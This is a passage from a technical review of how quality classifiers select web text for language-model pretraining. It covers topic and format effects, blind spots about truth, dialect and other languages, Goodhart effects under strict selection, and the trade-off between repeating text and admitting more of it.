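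The FineWeb-Edu classifier's effects on benchmarks match the subjects it favors. In *Organize the Web*, selecting data with the classifier raised a 1-billion-parameter model's score on ARC-Easy's science questions from 62.2 to 71.9 percent. The model's score fell from 57.5 to 56.0 percent on HellaSwag and from 49.9 to 47.9 percent on Social IQa, which tests reasoning about social situations.

### How much of the benefit remains when the mix is fixed

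If a filter helps only by choosing more science and fewer product pages, a dataset builder could get the same benefit by setting the proportions directly and picking pages at random. Wettig, Lo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they copied each filter's mix of topics and formats but chose pages at random within each topic-format combination, such as tutorials about health. Second, they held the mix at the one the tiny models had predicted to be best for MMLU and HellaSwag together, then compared random pages with each filter's highest-scoring pages. The table gives average accuracy on nine tasks.

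| Mix of topics and formats | Random pages | FineWeb-Edu classifier's choice | DCLM classifier's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pool's own mix | 51.6 | – | – |
| The FineWeb-Edu classifier's mix | 53.8 | 54.2 | – |
| The DCLM classifier's mix | 52.8 | – | 55.1 |
| The mix tuned for two benchmarks | 54.6 | 56.2 | 56.1 |

Copying only a classifier's mix of topics and formats recovers 84 percent of the gain over the unfiltered pool for the FineWeb-Edu classifier, but only 35 percent for the DCLM classifier. For the FineWeb-Edu classifier, copying the topics alone recovers 29 percent of the gain, and copying the formats alone recovers 33 percent.

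The FineWeb-Edu classifier's choice of pages adds only 0.4 points when its mix of topics and formats is held fixed. This may be partly because the classifier selects more than half of the pool's science and technology text, so a random draw of the same size includes many of the same pages. The DCLM classifier's choice of pages adds 2.3 points, which suggests that it detects something useful that the topic and format labels miss.

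Under the tuned mix, the FineWeb-Edu classifier gains 1.6 points over random pages and the other classifier gains 1.5. The 1.6 is hard to reconcile with the FineWeb-Edu classifier's earlier gain of 0.4. The value of picking good pages may depend on the mix, and some of the difference may be noise, since the results have no error ranges. Both classifiers seem to do more than choose subjects and formats, but when the FineWeb-Edu classifier is used alone, most of its gain seems to come from the mix it selects.

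Perplexity is another reason not to rely on the FineWeb-Edu classifier's choice of pages. On held-out text from the pool, the model trained on random pages had a perplexity of 12.1. Copying the FineWeb-Edu mix of categories raised it to 12.9, and using the pages the classifier chose raised it to 14.7. The choice of pages within categories therefore accounts for most of the increase in perplexity but little of the benchmark gain. Perhaps the classifier narrows the register within each category by keeping the most textbook-like tutorials and the most formal blogs.

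Neither test completely removes the effect of register, because the format labels partly describe register. A knowledge article, for example, has a neutral style by definition. The topics are also broad. Science and technology includes everything from mathematics to engineering, so a filter can still shift the balance within it. Some of the remaining gain could therefore come from finer choices of subject or style, and the rest from traits the labels don't cover, such as correct spelling.

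The missing comparison would keep the pool's own mix and use each classifier to select the best pages in every category. DataMan's main experiment comes closer because it balanced sources and subjects. The Score 5 model still beat the Score 4 model, so subject balance alone doesn't explain DataMan's benefit. But the team didn't balance formats, so a preference for formal prose could still explain it.

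### When a preference for explanatory prose is useful

Builders might reply that none of this is a fault. They want a model that can answer questions and explain things, so it makes sense to train it on explanatory prose. Even a scorer that mostly detects register could be a good practical tool if useful content tends to be written in the register it favors.

Some evidence supports this. After Wettig and colleagues trained their QuRating models on chatbot conversations, the model built on text with high educational value won 57.3 percent of comparisons against the one built on random text. Educational value was the only one of their four criteria to give a clear advantage. However, GPT-4 judged the comparisons and may itself be biased toward textbook-like answers.

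High-scoring pages also tend to be good in the ordinary sense. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports a manual review of the 25 highest- and lowest-ranked samples from its classifiers. The top ones were informative and well structured, and the bottom ones were badly written or uninformative. This is reassuring about the extremes, but most decisions concern pages nearer the threshold, such as the rewritten tea review.

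Quality scorers may favor the kind of text found in benchmarks. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a family of English and French models, describes hiding 35 benchmark samples in a large collection of documents and scoring everything with four classifiers. The classifiers that made training more efficient generally ranked the benchmark samples higher. The report suggests that classifiers focused on educational content favor exam-style questions and step-by-step solutions.

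Text that resembles a test may teach the skills that the test measures. But if test questions have leaked into the pool, a filter that ranks them highly will concentrate them. If the filter keeps the top 5 percent of the text, each leaked question it keeps makes up twenty times as large a share of the training data as before. Li and colleagues found no sign that leaked MMLU questions explained the DCLM classifier's gain, but each new pool needs its own check.

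The answer also depends on which benchmarks a builder cares about. Academic writing helps on MMLU, while tutorials and pages about homes and hobbies help on HellaSwag. DataMan's results show a similar split. Of the selections Peng and colleagues tested, choosing by creativity gave the best average on three commonsense tasks, at 60.6. Choosing by professionalism gave 54.8, slightly below the 55.0 for random text, though it did better than creativity on reading comprehension and world knowledge. In the QuRating experiments, choosing text low in facts or required expertise improved scores on all three commonsense tasks.

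Favoring an academic register therefore helps for some purposes and hurts for others, apart from the question of whose writing it excludes. Builders can correct part of the imbalance by setting the mix themselves. In *Organize the Web*, imposing the tuned mix on data selected by the FineWeb-Edu classifier raised the trained model's HellaSwag score from 56.0 to 62.5 percent and barely changed its MMLU score, which went from 34.3 to 34.2 percent.

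Fixing the mix doesn't show whether register itself helps training. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz didn't train any models on their rewritten pages. A direct test would train one model on pages that pass the threshold only after rewriting, a second on the original versions of those pages, and a third on pages that passed without rewriting. If the first model matched the third, rewarding the register would be justified. If it did no better than the second, the higher scores would not reflect better training data. The answer matters most to builders who train a rewriter against a quality score, since the rewriter can learn an academic tone just because that tone scores well.

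## What the scorers miss: truth, redundancy, minority writing and other languages

The text a scorer reads shows a page's register, layout and subject, but not whether its claims are true or how many similar pages are already in the corpus. Scorers also handle some kinds of writing badly because their builders gave little thought to them.

### Accuracy without truth

DataMan's accuracy rating mainly measures correct language, so a well-written article claiming that vitamin C cures malaria could earn a 5. In a harmless example from Peng and colleagues, the opening of the Fitzgerald novel, about the family of a man who never existed, got a 5 for accuracy. That is a fair rating of the prose, but it can't help a builder separate fact from invention. None of the other specific criteria measures truth either.

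The FineWeb-Edu prompt has the same gap, since none of its five points requires an explanation to be correct. A capable teacher model might mark down an obvious falsehood anyway, but a small scorer would struggle to copy that judgment. For a 500-word page, a fastText model that uses single words and neighboring pairs averages 999 items. Changing one date in the middle of the page alters only three of them, one word and two pairs, so the score will barely move. A scorer built on embeddings has more information to use, but a small embedding model is unlikely to store enough facts to catch the wrong date.

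The one direct test of whether a quality filter favors factually reliable sources used an old filter, GPT-3's classifier, which Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt from its published description in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site considered factually reliable and 7,700 from outlets it considered unreliable, and found no significant difference between the two sets of scores (p = 0.085). With samples of this size, that p-value means that the shares of the two groups passing any given threshold differed by at most about 2 percentage points. The comparison is weaker than one between true and false articles would be, because the site rated outlets, not individual articles, and unreliable outlets also print plenty of true stories.

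Nobody seems to have published such a test of DataMan, the FineWeb-Edu classifier or the DCLM classifier. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found that planting biased comments on pages didn't significantly change whether the pages passed filters that included a current quality classifier. However, they didn't compare true text with false text.

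If a filter passes true and false articles at the same rate, a pool in which 2 percent of the articles are false yields a selection in which 2 percent are false. That share could rise if the false articles are unusually polished. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz showed that encyclopedic wording alone can lift a page over the FineWeb-Edu threshold.

Gururangan and colleagues also compared the GPT-3 filter's scores with examiners' grades on 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and found a correlation of only 0.12. Scores depended far more on the essay question than on the grade. On a scale of 0 to 100, essays about whether advertisements exaggerate the quality of products scored 67 points higher than essays on the question used for comparison, while the gap between high and low grades was about 7 points. The filter also scored Pulitzer-winning poetry and drama below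 other Pulitzer-winning books and below amateur fan fiction.

Researchers can make the same mistake when they test a scorer. To check classifiers in other languages, *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* used machine-written encyclopedia articles as examples of better text. The French example in its appendix, an article about the octopus, describes the radula as an internal skeleton, when it is actually a toothed feeding organ. An article like that tests only whether a classifier recognizes encyclopedic writing, which isn't always reliable.

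### The thousandth good page

Suppose a pool has a thousand pages explaining photosynthesis. Each scores 5, and each states 20 of the same 25 facts in its own words, so a program that looks for copied text removes none of them. Another page describes how the farmers of one valley share irrigation water. It rambles and scores 3, but it states 12 facts that appear nowhere else in the pool.

The first photosynthesis page adds 20 facts to the corpus. If each page's selection of facts is random, the second adds 4 on average and the third 0.8. In general, page n adds

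20 × 0.2^(n − 1)

new facts. By the thousandth page, the others have already stated each fact about 800 times, and there is nothing left to add. The irrigation page still adds 12 facts. Top-k selection nevertheless takes all thousand photosynthesis pages before it considers the irrigation page, because it compares 5 with 3 and has no record of what it has already taken.

The count undervalues early repeats. Models often need to see a fact several times, and different explanations may help them use it, so the tenth photosynthesis page is probably worth more than its value under the formula, though this argument is much weaker for the thousandth. DataMan's originality rating doesn't detect this kind of redundancy, because it measures repetition within a document.

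Deduplication by meaning removes some of these pages, but pages just below its similarity threshold can still have much the same content. Comparing every pair of pages is also infeasible at web scale. *CuraWeb* samples from 6.4 billion deduplicated documents, which would make about 2 × 10¹⁹ pairs. It instead groups the documents into roughly 49,000 clusters by embedding, gives each document a diversity score, and combines that with its quality score into one sampling weight. But a cluster holds about 130,000 documents on average. If the irrigation page shares a cluster with many ordinary farming pages, a score based on the cluster may not reflect how rare the page is.

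*Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025) reports that the computation required is also why builders seldom optimize quality and diversity together on corpora of trillions of tokens.

Selecting for several kinds of merit takes less computation. *Learning from the Best, Differently* (2025) notes that quality ratings overlap heavily, as DataMan's do, so it converts them into uncorrelated dimensions and takes the best documents from each. In its experiments, subsets made only of top-scoring documents consistently did worse than samples from a broader range of scores, and combining dimensions improved the results substantially. This helps with pages that are good in an unusual way, but it doesn't count repeats, so a thousand photosynthesis pages could all be near the top of the same dimension.

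### Judging a long text by part of it

The FineWeb-Edu classifier takes at most 512 tokens of input, so it scores a 5,000-token essay on roughly its first tenth. An essay that opens with an anecdote may score lower than one that opens with a definition, even if the rest of it is better. Conversely, a page with a good introduction keeps its score when the rest is advertising or machine-written filler.

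DataMan avoids this problem by scoring everything, but it scores each 1,024-token piece separately. The second half of a proof may use symbols defined in the first half, and a chapter's last pages may seem to start in the middle of a thought. Ratings for coherence and topic focus can't reflect how the pieces fit together. If a book repeats a passage 3,000 tokens later, the repetition won't lower its originality ratings.

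Splitting a text into pieces also means that selection can keep some pieces and drop others. Suppose a 10,000-token chapter is split into ten pieces, and all ten get an Overall Score of 5. In the main DataMan experiment, about one in six documents with that score entered the training set, so one or two pieces of the chapter would be kept. If the draws are independent, the chance of keeping both pieces in a given neighboring pair is about 3 percent. These gaps did no extra harm to the test models, which could process only 1,024 tokens at once, but a model meant to follow an argument across a whole book would lose training material it needs.

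We don't know how much either method degrades a trained model. As an easy first check, a builder could score the opening, middle and end of the same long pages and see how often the three scores would lead to different decisions.

Length can also affect the score directly. In the GPT-3 filter that Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt, doubling the length of a student's opinion piece raised its score by about 9 points out of 100, after controlling for topic and pronoun use. A filter with this tendency puts brief, complete answers at a disadvantage, although the longer pieces may have scored higher because they were more substantial.

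### Whose pages the early filters dropped

Gururangan and colleagues mainly wanted to know whose writing the GPT-3 filter preferred. They collected 910,000 articles published between 2010 and 2019 by 1,410 American high school newspapers, then matched each school to public data about its area. School newspapers are useful for this because they are the same kind of publication, written by people of similar age.

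The filter gave higher average scores to articles from larger schools and from schools in wealthier, more educated and more urban areas. Each effect was small, but they add up. A doubling of local home values went with 1 extra point out of 100, and so did an increase of 17 percentage points in the share of adults with degrees. Suppose one school is in a county that is 80 percent rural, where a fifth of adults have degrees and the median home costs $150,000. Another is in a county that is 10 percent rural, where three fifths have degrees and the median home costs $600,000. By the study's estimates, the second school's articles would score about 9 points higher.

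These factors explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools. The analysis by school also didn't control for what the students wrote about, and topic had large effects. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points above those about food. If students in richer areas write more about national politics, the filter could favor their newspapers for their topics alone. It would still be more likely to remove the poorer schools' writing from the corpus.

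In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to adults. They found 10.3 million websites with a page describing the person or organization behind the site, and extracted occupations, locations and interests from those descriptions. They took another page from each site and ran it through ten filters: four reference-set classifiers, a perplexity score, a set of hand-written rules and four programs that identify English.

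One of the classifiers, much like GPT-3's, used Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit as its trusted text. When it kept only the top tenth of all pages, it kept 38 percent of those from news correspondents' sites and 37 percent of those from game developers'. When it removed only the bottom tenth, it removed 33 percent of the pages from home inspectors' sites and 24 percent of those from realtors'. A filter unrelated to occupation would have kept or removed about 10 percent in each case. Most of the difference seems to come from subject matter, since the classifier also scored news highly and pages about homes poorly. More prestigious occupations had slightly higher scores overall.

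All the filters preferred individuals' pages to organizations', partly because organizations' pages tended to be shorter and more repetitive. Lucy and colleagues had expected the opposite, because organizations have editors and budgets. The expected link between a country's wealth and its scores was also not significant.

Geography mattered more in the language filter, which removes pages that aren't in English before they reach the quality scorer. One widely used language-identification program was 2.4 times as likely to remove English-language pages associated with East Asia as those associated with Northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed languages or printed the same text in two, while others contained names that the program misclassified as foreign words.

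DataMan could repeat that bias, because one of its criteria rewards consistent use of one language. The bad examples that Peng and colleagues used to tune and check this criterion included bilingual posts and mixed-language blogs. Many people ordinarily write that way, so a low rating would penalize normal writing.

### Dialect and later filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) tested newer filters on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans use. A sentence such as "He be driving" follows that grammar, but a scorer trained on edited prose may treat it as a mistake.

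One study ran 16 filters for language, toxicity and quality on web pages that a detection program had classified as African American Language or White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the African American Language texts. Two of the three exceptions used Wikipedia as trusted text, so a formal reference set doesn't always produce this bias. The African American Language texts were also about a third shorter on average, which may explain part of the difference for filters that favor longer texts.

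The team then measured how much African American Language remained in finished corpora. It made up about 0.03 percent of documents in FineWeb and 0.0009 percent in FineWeb-Edu. Its share fell roughly thirtyfold, and the corpus as a whole also shrank.

The detection program makes these numbers less reliable. Annotators who spoke the variety found its features in only 45 percent of the texts that the program had classified with modest confidence, and in 23 percent of those with the highest confidence. Many of the texts without those features were lists of search terms and artists' names. An educational filter should drop such lists, so the thirtyfold fall doesn't measure how the filter treats everyday speech. A better test would be to write the same lesson in both varieties and compare the scores. DataMan needs this test too, because its grammar rating depends on which variety's grammar the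 teacher model rates as correct.

Simply keeping more of the flagged text would be a poor remedy. In one corpus, annotators judged that about half of the texts with the relevant features were probably not written by a native speaker. These included advertisements in which companies imitated the variety. Genuine conversation is also scarce on the web, so Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters.

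### Scoring other languages through shared embeddings

All the scorers above mainly score English text. Collecting trusted text or a large model's ratings for every other language would be expensive, and many languages have little text to collect. Most recent projects avoid this problem by using a multilingual embedding model, which gives a German lesson on gravity and a Spanish one similar lists of numbers. A small network then learns to turn those numbers into a quality score. If the embeddings represent quality similarly across languages, a network trained on examples in one language can score text in another.

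FineWeb2-HQ, a corpus from the Swiss university EPFL, used this design with a separate classifier for each of 20 languages. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* reports that training on 15 percent of the tokens was enough to match a model trained on the unfiltered corpus. That April 2026 study, also from EPFL, tested whether a classifier must be trained on a language to score pages in it. When a classifier trained on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic scored French pages, its ranking had a correlation of 0.88 with that of a classifier trained on French.

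The EPFL team then trained 1-billion-parameter models on the selected French text. Training on the Nordic classifier's selection gave an average accuracy of 41.5 percent on eight tasks, compared with 40.9 percent for the French classifier's selection and 39.5 percent for unfiltered text. The 0.6-point lead over the French classifier may be chance, since changing the random sample used to train a classifier moved French results by as much as 0.8 points.

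The classifiers' positive examples included questions from a multilingual MMLU and from INCLUDE, a test of regional knowledge. Three of the eight tasks were versions of these two tests, and they account for 78 percent of the Nordic classifier's gain over unfiltered text. The average gain on the other five was 0.7 points. The classifier may have learned to find pages that resemble exam material, which looks similar in any language. The team acknowledges that it can't tell whether the classifiers respond to quality or to formatting shared by the positive examples.

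A classifier trained on the other Romance languages, without French, agreed less well with the French one, at 0.71. The team suggests that the grammar of Spanish or Italian may have skewed its scores. But this classifier also used a larger and different set of positive examples than the Nordic one, which could equally explain the drop.

The October 2026 study *Adapting English Quality Classifiers* applies an English standard of quality to other languages. The team translated about 5 million web pages from 100 languages into English, instructing the translation model to preserve even typing errors, and scored the translations with the FineWeb-Edu and DCLM classifiers. They then trained a small network to predict those scores from embeddings of the original pages. The translation took about 750 GPU hours.

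One version of the network learned only from quality scores for English pages, although its underlying embedding model had been trained on many languages. The table compares 1-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens in English and 20 other languages. Three of the nine tasks are in English only. The scores are percentages, and the averages for the two groups are recalculated from the individual task scores.

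| How the training text was selected | Three English tasks | Six multilingual tasks | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules only | 41.65 | 36.95 | 38.52 |
| FineWeb-Edu scores, learned from English only | 45.74 | 38.30 | 40.78 |
| FineWeb2-HQ | 45.94 | 38.45 | 40.94 |
| FineWeb2-HQ method, one classifier for over 100 languages | 46.36 | 38.64 | 41.21 |
| FineWeb-Edu scores, learned from English and 100 other languages | 47.02 | 38.61 | 41.41 |

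The network trained only on English beat hand-written rules by 2.3 points overall, but 60 percent of that gain came from the three English tasks. It gained 1.35 points on the multilingual tasks, which is still useful for a classifier with no examples in those languages. The more elaborate methods were at most 0.34 points ahead of it on those tasks.

Evidence is thinner for languages with less text. For those outside the top 100, the team didn't train language models but compared the classifier's scores with ratings from three large models. The correlations were positive in all but two cases, one in Asháninka, a language of Peru, and one in Hote, from Papua New Guinea. But the large models also used the FineWeb-Edu prompt, and they may not read such languages well. The classifier's scores were also lower for languages missing from its training set, so using one fixed threshold for every language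 would delete too much text from the smallest ones. The team avoided this by keeping the top 10 percent of each language.

A quality classifier can fail even in Arabic, which has hundreds of millions of speakers. For *Tahakom LLM Guidelines and Recipes* (2025), which describes building an Arabic model, people labeled a sample of text as high or low quality. On one web subset, one of the paper's fastText classifiers performed poorly and another only moderately well. The paper notes that large-scale studies of such filtering for Arabic remain limited.

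### Would the benchmarks notice a loss of local writing?

A filter that applies an English idea of education to Basque or Japanese text might keep articles on photosynthesis and drop local history, recipes and village news. Most of the multilingual tasks couldn't detect such a loss. Several, including versions of ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, are translated from English, so a model can do well on them by learning the same general science and common sense in another language.

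INCLUDE is better suited to the question because it tests regional knowledge. In the October study, the INCLUDE score rose from 28.2 percent with hand-written rules to 29.5 percent with the English-only classifier. The gain is mildly reassuring, and this classifier, unlike the FineWeb2-HQ ones, had no INCLUDE questions among its training examples. But INCLUDE measures only knowledge that fits into a multiple-choice question, and a model could learn that from encyclopedia articles even if the classifier removed most text by local writers.

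The team also tested models with 8 billion parameters on CulturalBench, which measures cultural knowledge. Models trained on text selected by the all-language classifier scored 61.6 percent, compared with 59.3 for the English-only version and 61.4 for the strongest FineWeb2-HQ method. The English-only classifier may therefore discard some culturally useful text. The differences for single countries are too small to interpret. The Japanese scores, for example, are consistent with a set of 53 questions, on which the English-only version got three fewer right than the FineWeb2-HQ method.

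That experiment could have missed a loss of cultural knowledge. Each model had trained on 9.5 trillion tokens before training on the filtered text, which made up less than 1 percent of its total training. The CulturalBench comparison also left out a model that finished its training on text filtered only by rules. The results can therefore show whether one classifier causes a greater loss than another, but not whether all of them cause some loss.

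A more direct test would be to set aside local newspapers, forums and stories before filtering, then measure how well the trained models predict them. Native readers could also compare samples of kept and discarded pages. English dialects need the same kind of test. Deas and colleagues point out that the benchmarks used to make most filtering decisions probably contain hardly any African American Language, so a builder could remove nearly all of it from a corpus without seeing a benchmark score fall.

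## How strictly to select, and where the gains stop

A builder who keeps only 1 percent of a pool, rather than discarding just the worse half, relies on the most extreme scores, where the scorer's largest errors are concentrated. Strict selection also means repeating the selected data more often in training.

### Selection as optimization

Keeping only the highest-scoring pages in a pool is a simple form of optimization, and the smaller the share kept, the stronger the optimization. By Goodhart's law, a measure gets worse once people use it as a target, and how much worse depends on the errors the scorer makes.

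Suppose each page has a true value V for training, and the scorer adds an error E:

score = V + E

If value V and error E are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, they contribute equally, on average, to a high score. Pages that score 3 therefore have an average value of 1.5. In the top 10 percent of pages, the average score is 2.48, with 1.24 from value and 1.24 from error. In the top 1 percent, value and error each average 1.88.

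Value still rises with stricter selection here, although the score overstates the gain by a factor of two. Stricter selection also increases the share of whatever the scorer overrates. If it overrates encyclopedic wording, the bias toward such wording is about 50 percent stronger in the top 1 percent than in the top 10 percent. The gains in value also shrink, since discarding the first nine tenths of the pool adds 1.24 and discarding nine tenths of the remainder adds only another 0.64.

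The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning it is usually modest but occasionally very large. Suppose 1 page in 200 also has a feature that adds 10 to its score but nothing to its value. The table gives the average value of the pages kept.

| Share kept | Perfect scorer | Normal error | Normal error, with 1 page in 200 overrated by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
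| 10% | 1.75 | 1.24 | 1.19 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1.88 | 1.02 |
| 0.5% | 2.89 | 2.04 | about 0 |

The overrated pages make up 5 percent of the selection at the 10 percent cut-off and half of it at 1 percent. At 0.5 percent they make up almost all of it, and the selection is about as good as a random draw. The forklift page that ranked second by measured influence may be a real example of an overrated page.

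### An early reversal, and lost variety

In *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, Leo Gao tested the assumption that stricter filtering always helps. Gao used a GPT-3-style classifier with OpenWebText2 as the trusted text, and varied the filter so that it discarded between 41 and 93 percent of the documents. Each setting drew on enough raw text to produce 40 gigabytes, and Gao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on each resulting dataset.

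As filtering became stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose and then fell. Several tasks were too noisy to show a trend, but most of the others followed the same pattern. The strictest filter was almost never the best, and the point where accuracy began to fall differed from task to task.

Gao suspected "regressional" Goodharting, the effect in the normal example, where selecting for a noisy score also selects for noise. By itself, that effect slows the gain but doesn't reverse it. Gao's second experiment points to lost variety instead. The share of each selection that resembled books rather than OpenWebText held steady until the filter discarded about 60 percent of documents, then dropped sharply. The share resembling medical abstracts began to fall even earlier. If the classifier had recognized good writing in general, both shares should have grown. Each share also dropped before accuracy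 fell on the related task, LAMBADA for books and PubMedQA for medicine.

The score-plus-error formula can't represent this loss, because it gives the thousandth page on photosynthesis the same value as the first.

The 2021 result doesn't establish a cut-off for other scorers. Stricter selection kept improving performance with the DCLM classifier and in most of the runs by Nait Saada and colleagues. The gains from filtering also vary by benchmark. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, selecting text similar to benchmark questions cut the computation needed to reach a given score about tenfold on ARC-Easy but less than twofold on WinoGrande.

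### Repeat the best text or accept more of the rest?

Strictness and repetition are linked by simple arithmetic:

passes over the text = token budget / (share kept × size of pool)

Published corpus sizes can include a lot of repeated text. The DCLM corpus has 3.8 trillion tokens and FineWeb-Edu has 1.3 trillion, but Su and colleagues estimate that removing near-copies leaves only about 1 trillion and 0.2 trillion, respectively. Training for 15 trillion tokens on DCLM alone would therefore mean about 15 passes over its distinct text, and doing so on FineWeb-Edu alone would mean about 75.

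Yu and Xiong used the DCLM classifier to select data from their 72-billion-token pool, and compared strict with loose selection. The score is the average over 22 tasks, with a maximum of 1.

| Model size | Distinct text | Share of pool | Passes | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 7.2 billion | 10% | 4 | 28.8 billion | 0.190 |
| 400 million | 14.4 billion | 20% | 2 | 28.8 billion | 0.189 |
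| 1.4 billion | 7.2 billion | 10% | 4 | 28.8 billion | 0.286 |
| 1.4 billion | 14.4 billion | 20% | 2 | 28.8 billion | 0.271 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 40% | 4 | 115.2 billion | 0.279 |

For the 1.4-billion-parameter model, four passes over the strict selection clearly beat two passes over the looser one. About three quarters of the gap came from reading comprehension and symbolic problem solving. In the last row, a model trained for four times as long on the top 40 percent still did worse than the one trained on the top 10 percent. At 400 million parameters, the strict and looser selections performed about equally overall, with the looser one better on commonsense tasks and worse on world knowledge.

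The gains from repeating data also level off. Yu and Xiong trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model for almost four passes over 14.4 billion tokens, then continued to almost six. The extra training raised its score only from 0.354 to 0.356.

Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025), in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, measured that limit on larger models. They trained models on the DCLM corpus and on the roughly ten times larger pool from which the classifier had selected it, using the same token budget for both. The table shows their results for a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained on 252 billion tokens of DCLM text. Weight decay is a setting that steadily shrinks a model's parameters toward zero, which discourages memorization.

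| Passes | Usual weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.550 | 0.547 | 0.546 |
| 2 | 0.541 | 0.546 | 0.545 |
| 5 | 0.532 | 0.539 | 0.528 |
| 10 | 0.489 | 0.523 | 0.513 |

Ten passes worsened the result by 0.061 at the usual weight decay. Doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of that difference, and ten passes over the filtered text then beat one pass over the larger pool. The ten-pass model saw only 25 billion distinct tokens, or two per parameter. Fang and colleagues suggest raising weight decay with the square root of the number of passes, which would roughly triple it for ten passes, although doubling worked better in the table.

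Repetition reduced the benefit of a better corpus at least as much as that of a worse one. Filtered text starts from a higher score, so it can lose more before the larger pool overtakes it. When the model was enlarged without adding training tokens, this happened after fewer repetitions. Fang and colleagues also expect the larger pool to do better when text is much scarcer than computation, because a few passes over it should then beat many passes over the filtered part.

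### When no filter wins

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked which text gives the best model if computation is unlimited. They drew 670 million tokens at random from raw Common Crawl and made five filtered versions. The loosest filter only checked for common English words and kept 50 percent of the text, while the full DCLM pipeline kept 2.1 percent. They trained models of many sizes for many passes on each version and compared the lowest losses on three outside text collections.

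Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better when trained on the raw text than on any of the five filtered versions. At 15 million parameters, the model trained on raw text showed no sign of catching up with those trained on four of the filtered versions, even after 100 billion training tokens.

The win over DCLM is weaker evidence than it seems, because DCLM kept only 2.1 percent of this pool, or 14 million tokens, and a large model quickly exhausts so little text. The win over the loosest filter is better evidence that the discarded half contained useful text, since that filter kept more than 300 million tokens.

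Mohri and colleagues also added junk deliberately. Mixing in other web pages with their words in random order lowered the 330-million-parameter model's final loss at every dose except the highest, which was eight times the size of the pool. That run was still improving when it stopped. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris". Strings of random letters, which carry no such information, did less harm as models grew.

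A simplified linear model suggests why size matters. Suppose that each kind of text has its own pattern, that the inputs always reveal which kind a text is, and that the model has room for r patterns. Its lowest possible error is then

noise + σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

where the σ terms are the strengths of the patterns, from strongest to weakest, so the sum covers those that don't fit. A small model gives up useful patterns to make room for junk, while a large one has room for both. This explains why junk needn't hurt a large model, but not why it would help.

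The argument doesn't cover false statements that look like true ones. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn the wrong capital of France if enough pages contain that error. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and had GPT-5 mini judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Most pages did neither. This is mildly reassuring about textbook facts but provides little evidence about disputed subjects.

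A larger pool also increases the training needed before raw text beats filtered text. With a 1-billion-parameter model, raw text beat text filtered by hand-written rules after about one pass over the 670-million-token pool, three over 2 billion tokens and ten over 10 billion. With an 80-million-parameter model, it never did so on the largest pool. Mohri and colleagues estimate that for the full 240 trillion tokens of DCLM's raw pool, training would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations before raw text came out ahead, roughly 2,000 times their figure for frontier training runs. This is a very long extrapolation, since ten passes over 10 billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model take about 6 × 10²⁰ operations.

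These results are compatible with Yu and Xiong's. Yu and Xiong's 72 billion tokens had already passed hand-written rules that keep about 13 percent of a raw crawl, so they correspond to about 550 billion raw tokens. A 1.4-billion-parameter model would probably need far more than four passes before adding the rest of such a pool helped. The two studies also measured different things, benchmark scores in one and prediction loss in the other, and loss tends to favor broader text. Filtering still helps a builder with a fixed budget and a small model. The case for a looser filter grows with the size of the model and with the number of times it would otherwise repeat the best pages. The benchmark-targeted experiments found the same trend even without repetition.

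### Sampling and quotas

Temperature sampling, the method from QuRating, favors high-scoring pages without imposing a hard cut-off. In the normal example, with scores rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, drawing a small part of a large pool with weights e^(s/τ) raises the average score by 1/τ and leaves the spread unchanged. Taking the top 10 percent raises average value by 1.24 but shrinks the spread of scores from 1 to 0.41, while sampling at τ = 2 raises average value by only 0.35. Sampling therefore gives up much of the gain in value to keep more variety. It offers little protection against enormous scoring errors, because the sample is still likely to include a grossly overrated page.

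Sampling worked better overall than top-k selection in the experiments by Wettig and colleagues. When they selected for educational value, the two methods had the same task average, but top-k selection had much worse perplexity. When they selected for required expertise, top-k selection averaged 43.9, below the 44.9 for random text, while sampling at τ = 2 averaged 46.0. Most of the gap between the two methods came from commonsense tasks, where top-k selection scored 48.7 and sampling 55.5. Every top-k selection did worse than random text on at least one task.

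Sampling also left far smaller gaps than top-k selection in whose pages were kept. Wettig and colleagues sampled a tenth of the personal and company websites in the AboutMe collection by educational value at τ = 2. This kept 16 percent of the pages about research and universities and 6 percent of those about women's fashion.

Topic quotas deal with scoring errors that all pages on a topic share. The builder labels each page by topic, decides how much text each topic should supply, and takes the highest-scoring pages within each topic. A chemistry lesson then competes only with other chemistry pages, so it gains nothing if the scorer rates all chemistry too high. If half of the error's variance in the normal example came from topics, quotas would raise the average value of the top 10 percent from 1.24 to 1.43. But quotas also prevent the scores from shifting the selection toward topics that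 really are more valuable, so the builder has to choose the shares well.

Fixing each category's share of the data preserves variety only if the categories are narrow enough. In the QuRating experiments, top-k selection worsened perplexity even with the share of each source fixed, so most of the loss of variety must have happened within those broad sources.

### Giving better pages more copies

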